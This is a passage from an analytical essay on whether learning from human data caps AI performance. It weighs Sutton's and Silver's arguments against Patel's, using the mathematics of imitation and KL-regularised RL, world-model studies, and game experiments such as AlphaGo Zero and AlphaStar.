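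Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that an unexpected reply would not surprise the model, meaning the model would not change in response. Patel replied that next-token prediction consists of guessing and then updating on the surprise.

Each of them is right about a different stage. An improbable token changes the weights during pretraining, but after release the weights usually stay fixed, whatever users reply. So Sutton's point about surprise is mainly his complaint about the lack of continual learning, which The Decoder reports he still sees as the big unsolved prerequisite.

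### Imitation as one-token reinforcement learning

Patel describes imitation as RL with episodes one token long. If that is correct, pretraining does have a right answer at each step, which is the token the human wrote. Comparing the formulas for imitation and RL shows how accurate the description is.

Let π(y | x) be the probability the model gives to output y after text x, and let y* be what the human wrote. Pretraining moves the weights in the direction

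∇ log π(y* | x)

which is the direction that raises the log-probability of y* fastest. A policy-gradient algorithm samples outputs from the model itself and moves the weights, on average, in the direction

E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where r(y) is the reward and E is the average over the model's own outputs.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that the first formula is a special case of the second. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on sample answers, and it uses the same loss as pretraining. Let the reward be 1/π(y* | x) when the model's output matches the human's, and zero otherwise. The model produces the matching output with probability π(y* | x), so the probability and the reward cancel:

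π(y* | x) · [1/π(y* | x)] · ∇ log π(y* | x) = ∇ log π(y* | x)

Patel's description is therefore mathematically sound, but the reward is strange. Matching a token gives a reward of 2 if the model had assigned that token a probability of one half, and 100 if the probability was one in a hundred. In ordinary RL, the reward for an action does not depend on how likely the learner was to take it.

This weighting helps preserve uncommon answers. Suppose people continue a passage with one word 60% of the time and another word 40% of the time. With a plain reward of 1 for each match, the best policy is to always choose the more common word, which earns 0.6 on average. Copying the human frequencies would earn only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. But the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the words probabilities of 60% and 40%. Pretraining therefore keeps the less common continuation available, and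 RL can later reinforce it if it proves better.

The weighting can also do harm once a model is capable. Wu and colleagues removed it by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics, on sample solutions, its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary imitation and to 31.6% without the weighting. A model pretrained from random weights with the same change would barely learn, because it would start by giving every token a tiny probability.

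The formulas match, but the data come from different sources. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, good and bad. In pretraining it learns from what people wrote, and every human token gets the same credit, which *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes as a constant advantage of 1. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human token to which the model gave a low probability might contain new information, or might be a mistake or a matter of style. The loss produces a large correction in every case. This supports Sutton's claim that the training has no standard of right and wrong beyond what people wrote.

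The model's guesses also have no effect on the text that follows. Similarly, if a program learns chess by guessing each move in a grandmaster's games and guesses one that would lose the queen, the next position is still the one the grandmaster reached, so the program never has to play on without a queen. Sutton told Patel that such data are not experience, because a system in its normal life is never told which action it should have taken.

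Treating imitation as ordinary RL would also hide its main advantage, which is that the learner doesn't have to find the human's token by sampling. *GFT* (2026) describes imitation, written in this form, as RL with an extremely sparse reward. A learner that had to sample a token with a probability of one in a million would need a million guesses on average. In pretraining, the human's token is already in the data, so the training program can calculate the update directly.

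### Whether the truth can come later

In a reply that doesn't depend on the comparison with RL, Patel concedes that a prediction of what a person would say is not ground truth. He thinks it matters more whether a model of people helps a system begin to learn from ground truth. He compares Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurizing milk to stop heating it because people will drink it cold. Developers have used RL to train base models to solve Olympiad problems and write working applications, both of which Patel counts as tests against ground truth.

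According to this reply, a prior does not need a truth to be checked against from the start. In Bayesian statistics, the origin of a prior does not matter. Someone who knows nothing about horses can copy a bookmaker's odds. The list starts as a record of what other people believe, but it still works as a prior because the result of the race can confirm or correct it.

Sutton accepts that people can supply prior knowledge once a reward defines the right action, and RL with a verifier provides such a reward. His argument therefore shows that pretraining alone does not define the right action, but it does not rule out using the pretrained model as a prior when a reward is added later.

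The objection is stronger where no reliable test follows pretraining, as with advice whose results nobody tracks. Sutton could also say that a verifier written by engineers does not let the system check its knowledge for itself. Patel grants part of this, since he describes RL environments as playgrounds that people have furnished to teach particular skills.

### The base model as a Bayesian prior

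In one common form of RL, the base model is a prior in the exact mathematical sense. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the trained model π departs from the base model π₀, and the training algorithm maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the trained model's answers y. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the trained model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the base model.

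Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

r(y) = β · [log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z]

Substituting this into J makes the terms with π₀ cancel, leaving an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

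J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so J is largest there.

Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the base model supplies the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) takes the place of the second factor. The hypothesis is that y is a good answer, which gives the prior the kind of truth Sutton asked for.

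Suppose a model has two strategies for a problem and β is 0.1. The familiar strategy has a probability of 99% and earns a reward of 0.5, while the unusual one has a probability of 1% and earns 1. Before rescaling, their weights are:

familiar: 0.99 × exp(0.5/0.1) = 0.99 × 148.4 = 146.9

unusual: 0.01 × exp(1/0.1) = 0.01 × 22,026 = 220.3

The unusual strategy ends up with a probability of 220.3 / (146.9 + 220.3), or 60%. The table shows how this result depends on the starting probability and the strength of the penalty.

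| Starting probability of the unusual strategy | Final probability, β = 0.1 | Final probability, β = 0.05 | Final probability, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better strategy can remain rare under a strong penalty because people rarely use it, but under a weak penalty the reward overcomes any starting probability except zero. A language model never gives a possible text zero probability, because the function that produces its probabilities makes them all positive. But the formula describes the best policy, which an algorithm may not reach, and an algorithm cannot reinforce an answer that the model never samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), RL raised one model's chance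 of producing a particular sentence from 3.5% to 99.9%, while a model that started at 0% stayed there. Rewarding partial matches helped a model with a low starting probability.

The exact Bayesian result depends on the penalty. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the answers with the highest reward, whatever the base model was like. Korbak and colleagues consider this a defect because models trained that way tend to produce repetitive and less fluent text, but it may be what the developer wants for a problem with one right answer. Without the penalty, the base model is a prior only in the looser sense that it determines what the learner tries first. Stopping training early has an effect similar to a penalty, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the exact Bayesian result holds then.

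The mathematics also does not guarantee that the prior is accurate. π₀(y) measures how likely a person is to write answer y, and RL uses it as a first estimate of whether y is good. This works to the extent that people tend to write good answers. Sutton's distinction between predicting what people would say and predicting what will happen therefore still matters, but as a question about how good the prior is.

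### When the prior is good enough

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when next-token prediction gives good answers enough probability to be useful. Their measure, called coverage, compares the model π̂ with the source of its training data, π_D:

Cov_N = probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for answers y drawn from π_D

Cov_N is the share of answers that are at least N times less probable under the model than in the data, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling about N answers from the model and having a verifier pick the best succeeds if Cov_N is low and can fail if it is high.

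Coverage can be good even when the average loss is very high. If one answer in a thousand is of an unusual kind that, by chance, never appears in the training data, a model that gives such answers zero probability has an infinite expected loss, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yet it fails to cover only one answer in a thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction tends to achieve good coverage, and that long answers, which increase the total loss, need not make coverage worse.

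Their theory assumes that the data already contain good answers with a reasonable probability, and it applies most directly to sampling and selection. For RL, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. The theory therefore supports the substitute claim for tasks that people sometimes do well, but it offers no guarantee where nobody has written a good answer, which is where the ceiling claim matters most.

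### Whether language models contain world models

Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether a model trained on text has a world model. In the interview, Patel called language models the best world models that AI has produced. Sutton replied that a world model must predict what will happen, including the results of an action. Patel later wrote that part of the dispute is about words. He argued that if a system can teach people biology and history flexibly and coherently, refusing to call its knowledge a world model means defining the term by how the system was built.

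One way to look for such a model is to train a simple program to read information from a network's internal activity. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) summarizes research that found transformers representing the state of a game or the coordinates of places. It also cites failures in reasoning about causes over several steps and in keeping track of a changing situation. Finding a representation inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

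In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network does when it has to learn something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly.

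The researchers repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces. They found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples, and in three of the five laws the force did not depend on distance. With a comparison model that received the planets' true masses, velocities and positions, they found Newton's law. Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

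This is good evidence that a system can predict accurately without understanding the underlying rules. It is weaker evidence for Sutton's distinction, because the planetary data recorded events, not people's opinions, so the network was predicting what would happen and still did not find the law. The result fits better with another claim Sutton makes in the interview, that gradient descent solves the problems it is given but does not tend to find solutions that generalize well. These were also small networks trained on a single kind of sequence, while a language model's training data includes many explanations of Newton's law.

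Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested language models on something closer to Sutton's definition. A model read a description of a situation and an action, and had to predict exactly what the environment would report next. The environments were text simulations of places such as a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. In the laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three. In the shop, three examples did not help, and its accuracy stayed below 60%.

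The researchers also trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion weights on recordings of another AI system acting in these environments. Its accuracy rose to nearly 99% in the laboratory but only to 79% in the shop. They then let AI agents carry out tasks inside the trained model's simulation and replayed the same actions in the original environment. In the laboratory, the agents succeeded 91% as often this way as when they acted directly in the original environment, compared with 67% in the shop.

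Claude had therefore learned a partial model of what actions lead to from text alone, unless its later training supplied it. Qwen's scores don't measure pretraining alone, because Qwen also learned from about 40,000 recordings of the laboratory and 70,000 of the shop. They do show that a network first trained to predict people's words can later learn to predict the consequences of actions, at least in simple environments. Patel proposed using such a network this way.

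## The argument that human data sets a ceiling

A prior can speed up learning and still limit how far the learner eventually gets. Silver and Sutton both think human data has this effect, but their case consists of four separate arguments:

- Supply: developers are running out of human data that can still improve a strong model.
- Judgement: a system that learns from human ratings cannot find strategies that the raters undervalue.
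- Concepts: a system trained on human thought inherits its errors.
- Lock-in: researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it, and more general methods overtake them.

The arguments about supply, judgement and concepts appear in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The lock-in argument comes from Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and his interview with Patel. Some of these arguments are reasons not to start with pretraining, while others are only reasons to follow it with learning from experience.

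### The supply of human data

Silver and Sutton write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge a system can extract from human data is rapidly approaching a limit. In their view, developers have already used most of the high-quality sources or soon will. They say progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no figures for the slowdown or the amount of data left.

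In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens are a twentieth of that estimate, so training sets of that size could double just over four times before the text ran out. Even a stock three times as large would allow fewer than two doublings beyond that. The premise that human text is finite and that developers are nearing the limit is therefore reasonable.

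Models may still keep improving. Developers can choose better text or reuse the same text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as useful as training on new text. RL also creates new data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts that it generated itself. Silver and Sutton say that new data has to come from a process that improves along with the system, because any fixed way of generating it would soon fall behind. RL on a base model meets this condition, since a better model makes better attempts.

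Silver, like Patel, compares human data to fossil fuel. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he calls the data "an amazing shortcut" and describes systems that learn for themselves as a renewable fuel. He also says that trying to reach superintelligence through language models will fail. The comparison does not support that forecast, because a base model keeps what it has learned and can go on to learn from experience, even if a shortage of human data limits what developers can gain from more pretraining.

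### Rewards from human judgement

Suppose a model proposes a cake recipe, and an expert reads it and decides whether it is good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert scores the recipe before anyone has baked it. They say it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. If the expert dislikes a recipe that would have made a better cake, training makes the model less likely to propose it. A grounded reward would instead come from the people who ate the cake.

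The formula for the best policy under a penalty for departing from the base model shows how much this matters. Say the base model proposes an unusual recipe 1% of the time and a familiar one 99% of the time. Experts who only read the recipes give the familiar one 0.9 and the unusual one 0.1. Among people who eat the cakes, 50% like the familiar one and 70% like the unusual one, so the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.7. After RL, the model would propose the unusual recipe this often:

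| Source of the reward | Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reading the recipe | about 1 time in 300,000 | almost never |
| People eating the cake | 7% | 99.6% |

The base model is the same in all four cases. Weakening the penalty gives the reward more influence, which helps if the reward is accurate and does harm if it is not. A system not pretrained on human data would have the same ceiling if human raters supplied its reward.

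The argument also doesn't require developers to remove people from training. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though that experience includes people. Human feedback is consistent with the argument if the person reports a result rather than guessing it in advance.

Even with prejudgement, a system can learn to do some things that its raters cannot, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. About 900 comparisons were enough, and the raters did not have to demonstrate a backflip or describe one. But they could see how each attempt turned out, so their task was closer to judging a result than to predicting one. Raters have much less of this advantage when they must judge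 a proposed experiment before it is run.

Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user guide the reward when a goal is hard to measure. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps into a reward. If the user was unhappy with the result, that feedback would adjust the combination. They hope that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning, but they report no tests. The reward would also still reflect some human misjudgement, since a user may be satisfied with a poor exercise programme.

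### Inherited concepts

In their third argument, which concerns how people think, Silver and Sutton imagine training a system to reason from the human thought of different periods. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago by the will of a god. With data from 300 years ago, it might have used Newton's mechanics, and with data from 50 years ago, quantum mechanics. They write that without contact with the real world, even a sophisticated system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

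A system trained on old texts would plausibly pick up the errors of its period, but those texts also contain evidence against old theories. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity. A library from 1900 therefore held both a mistaken theory and a measurement that did not fit it. Researchers have begun to test whether models trained only on old texts can make discoveries like Einstein's. Confirming a new theory would still take new observations, as it did for Einstein.

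The history is also a reason to doubt that inherited ideas set a permanent limit. Newton studied Aristotle at university, and Einstein learned Newton's mechanics before he replaced it. Silver and Sutton credit such advances to people who formed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised their principles. They want an AI system to do the same and "test its inherited assumptions against reality", which requires the system to start with some inherited assumptions.

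Sutton's business partner Khurram Javed similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that scientific revolutions happen when a person who has absorbed existing knowledge builds new abstractions from experience and plans with them. He thinks current AI systems completely lack that skill. If he is right, the fault lies in how these systems learn, not in the fact that they started with human knowledge.

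A more limited version of the worry is harder to answer, because experience corrects a bad concept only if the concept leads to bad results. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the universe, yet astronomers used it to predict the positions of planets for over a thousand years. Rewarding a system for predictions of that accuracy would have done little to move it away from Ptolemy's model. But learning without human data does not guarantee good concepts either. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits, without any human theories, predicted the planets' positions but did not learn Newton's law.

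Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They expect a system that learns from experience to find a more efficient one, and mention that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Since AlphaProof began with human proofs, this suggests that a system can start with human methods and later move away from them.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and lock-in

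Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that he sees throughout 70 years of AI research:

1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into a program.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

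He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if they will always have the same amount, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the same budget buys about a hundred times as much after ten years, and methods that can use the increase will overtake those that can't.

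Sutton gives four examples. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search and self-play had the same success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

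Sutton says in the essay that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they usually do, for three reasons. Time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed to one approach, and human knowledge tends to make a method too complicated to benefit fully from more computation.

These examples are better evidence against writing human knowledge into a program than against learning from human data. The winning speech recognizers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and the winning vision networks learned from photographs that people had labelled. Even the chess program that beat Kasparov used openings that grandmasters had helped to prepare. Of the four fields, only Go offers a clear case in which a system trained without human examples replaced one trained with them. A language model resembles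 the winners in speech and vision, since it learns from human data and nobody programs the rules of grammar into it.

Sutton is undecided about whether language models support his essay. He told Patel that they are a way of using massive computation, but also of putting in a lot of human knowledge. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example. Taking in the internet allowed an enormous increase in scale, he said, but they may become a negative example because the internet is finite and relying on it eventually holds a system back.

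The negative half of this answer is a forecast that would come true if a system that learned only from experience overtook language models. A system that started as a language model and then did most of its learning from experience would be harder to classify, but it would still use general methods that improve with more computation. Patel told Sutton that supporters of language models already expect most future computation to go into experience, and asked why the models were the wrong place to begin. Sutton answered by citing the historical record. Later in the interview, when Patel asked about research after AI reaches human level, Sutton called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

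Recent history partly supports the lock-in argument. Silver and Sutton say that after language models succeeded, the field largely abandoned RL from experience, along with much of its work on exploration and value functions. But developers have since returned to RL and apply it to the same language models. Researchers' attachment to human data may have delayed the field by several years, but it did not prevent the models from learning in another way.

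### Starting with human data and stopping there

Silver and Sutton's main thesis concerns only imitation "in isolation", and they conclude by describing future systems as "Building on today's strong foundations, but moving beyond the limitations of human-derived data". They praise AlphaProof and DeepSeek's RL work, both of which started from human data. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they make the stronger claim that RL centred on human feedback has produced systems that "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

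In a 2026 talk, Sutton said that discovery consists of producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He said a purely generative model produces variations but cannot tell which are good. He compared its output to the research paper in an old joke, in which only the unoriginal parts are good.

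Sutton then listed systems that do evaluate their results and are "capable of true creativity and true discovery". They include AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and GT Sophy, which drives in a racing simulator. AlphaGo started with human games, AlphaProof with human proofs, and Claude Code with a language model. By Sutton's account, a system that starts with human data can make real discoveries, so the strong version of the ceiling claim is false.

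The weaker version needs an argument that pretraining has a lasting effect. The best candidate in Silver and Sutton's paper is the remark that strong priors from human data made exploration less necessary. They call for methods that find behaviour "radically different from human priors". A model's experience depends on what it does, so more experience would not necessarily lead it to strategies it rarely tries. The other arguments do not rule this out, and researchers can test it by comparing systems trained with and without human data, or by checking whether RL enables a model to do anything its base model could not.

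### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company is betting on the strong version of this argument. When he left DeepMind, Fortune (2026) reported that many considered him one of the most dogmatic supporters of RL, and that he had argued it was the only way to create AI that could surpass human knowledge. According to *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, one of the company's investors, the company's thesis is that human knowledge itself is the ceiling on intelligence.

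Another group of investors uses evolution to argue against pretraining. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point out that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate and relied on survival for feedback. Evolution's example shows that intelligence can arise without imitation, but not that a company can afford to produce it that way. By Ajeya Cotra's estimate, evolution took more than a quadrillion times as much computation as Llama 3's pretraining.

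Ineffable would therefore need a much more efficient route. Huang and Lin write that its system will learn "in a world built to teach it". Such a world could get around the cold-start problem with a curriculum. But if people design the lessons, they have to know which skills are worth learning and in what order. Some human knowledge would then enter through the environment, even though the training data contained none.

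The company has plenty of money to try. According to Kahn, its $1.1 billion seed round was the largest ever in Europe and valued it at $5 billion. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September it added six people whom it calls cofounders. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II after first learning to imitate human games.

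One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will lead the company's work on RL. He and Silver were among the DeepMind researchers who published a 2025 study in *Nature* in which a computer search discovered a new RL algorithm. The search repeatedly improved a learning rule by using it to train many simulated agents. The resulting algorithm beat human-designed algorithms on a standard set of Atari games and did well on games that the search had not used. This method is closer to evolution than pretraining is, because an outer loop improved how the agents learned without giving them human examples. But it worked in video games with clear scores, and the researchers designed the search.

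Ineffable has not yet shown that its approach works outside games. When Kahn asked about the new cofounders, the company confirmed their names and declined to say more.

### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, criticizes current AI on different grounds. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* says that the company's website describes its aim as developing intelligence from experience instead of large data sets. When Sutton announced the company, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", as Constantin reports, and said they needed fundamentally new ideas.

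The two founders base their approach on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. So a system can't learn everything in advance, and whatever it knows will be a rough approximation. It does best if it keeps adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want, which no training set could have included.

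This is a strong argument for learning after release, but it does not count against pretraining, because a rough approximation taken from human text could be a good starting point for that learning. Javed accepts this when he says that a system's experience should include exposure to human culture.

The hypothesis also leads Sutton to call synthetic data, which programs generate for training, "a big mistake". He says any program that generates it describes a much smaller world than the real one, leaving out details such as the wear in a robot's motors and what another person is thinking. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth using. To train a drone with synthetic data to navigate by echolocation, as bats do, experts would first have to work out what data to generate, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

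Sonya Huang of Sequoia objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulations and correct them whenever they did not match real roads. He would prefer an agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience. Javed's objection could also apply to the world that Ineffable plans to build. It is weaker in mathematics, where a proof checker applies the actual rules, and Sutton agrees that the rules of games and mathematics are already known.

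Oak Lab can build on a published result that predates the company. In 2024 Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *Nature* that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. When trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another, the networks eventually did no better on new tasks than a simple linear model. The researchers' solution, continual backpropagation, kept networks learning by repeatedly replacing a few little-used units with new ones that had random weights.

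This result suggests another way long pretraining could limit what a model learns later. But the cause would be the length of training and the algorithm, so a network trained for just as long on its own experience could have the same problem.

Sutton's larger design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would have an agent set its own subproblems, learn a skill for solving each, and use those skills to plan. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he presented it in Shanghai in July 2026 and said nobody could build it yet. He thought human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

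## Evidence from games, with and without human data

The most direct comparisons come from games, where researchers can train one program on human play and another without it, then have the two compete. Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2023 and used networks trained for a single game, not language models. They differ in what they held fixed, which affects how much each result shows about the effect of human data.

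### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The first version of AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of human players, using 100,000 games by strong amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). DeepMind then improved this network with RL by having it play against itself, and trained a second network to estimate who was winning. During play, a tree search used both networks to look ahead. In March 2016 a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

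In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and placed its first stones at random. It learned by repeating four steps:

1. A single network looks at the position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions.
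3. The program picks a move according to how often the search tried each one, and plays on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the actual winner more closely.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for each position is:

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. πₐ is the share of the search that went to move a, and pₐ is the probability the network gave that move. The second term is a cross-entropy loss, as in pretraining, but the network imitates its own search instead of a person. The search usually finds stronger moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve by imitating it.

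The search also shows how a prior can hold a learner back. At each point it tries the move with the highest sum of two numbers, the move's average result so far and a bonus:

bonus = c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

P(a) is the network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, but the network gives one a probability of 50% and the other 0.1%. The search will try the first about 500 times before it tries the second. Silver and colleagues replaced a quarter of each probability at the current position with random noise during training, so that the search would still consider unlikely moves.

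After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Scientific American reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

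### What the Go results compare

The 100–0 score exaggerates the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same set of games, each of two improvements added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, allows a fairer comparison. It used the same network architecture, RL algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but began by imitating human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

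| Program | Started from human games | Network design | Hand-designed inputs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Older | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Older | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Newer | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | Newer | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero leads AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points but AlphaGo Master by only 327. Even the smaller gap may not come entirely from Master's use of human games, since Master also used human-designed inputs and fast simulated games to judge positions. This comparison is the best evidence from Go for the weaker version of the ceiling claim. Master beat the best human players, which again contradicts the strong version.

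Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only to predict human moves. It predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% for the larger version after 40 days. But AlphaGo Zero beat this network within its first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. This illustrates Sutton's distinction between predicting what people will do and predicting what will happen. Because the imitating network had no RL training, the experiment shows the limits of imitation alone and doesn't test imitation followed by RL.

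Silver and colleagues say that learning Go from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did, took only a few hours longer than training on expert games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations those professionals had not known. Human beginners learn ladders, a type of capture, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training.

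AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. But Stockfish relied on chess knowledge that people had programmed into it, so its defeat is better evidence for "The Bitter Lesson" than for any conclusion about learning from human examples.

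### StarCraft II

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against a large group of other AI agents then made it better than 99.8% of them.

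The researchers tested the value of the human data in a smaller experiment with one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (RL from random weights) | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL after imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitating policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with added rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

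On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the weakest computer opponent tested, which comes with the game, scores 418. RL without human data scored below this very easy opponent.

The middle rows are harder to reconcile with the ceiling claim. RL after imitation improved the rating by only 84 points, but penalizing departures from human play added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of discovering new strategies. If a program that fights well with ground units starts building aircraft, it will play worse until it learns to use them, so RL discourages aircraft before they can become useful. Human games contain both strategies, and the penalty keeps the program trying both. Here the human prior broadened exploration, although Silver and Sutton worry that it narrows it.

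The experiment does not show what RL from random weights could achieve with much more training or a better way of exploring. OpenAI Five, which played the similarly complex game Dota 2, beat a professional team without learning from human games. But its developers supplied human knowledge by designing detailed rewards by hand and programming parts of its behaviour directly, and they also simplified some of the rules.

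### Diplomacy

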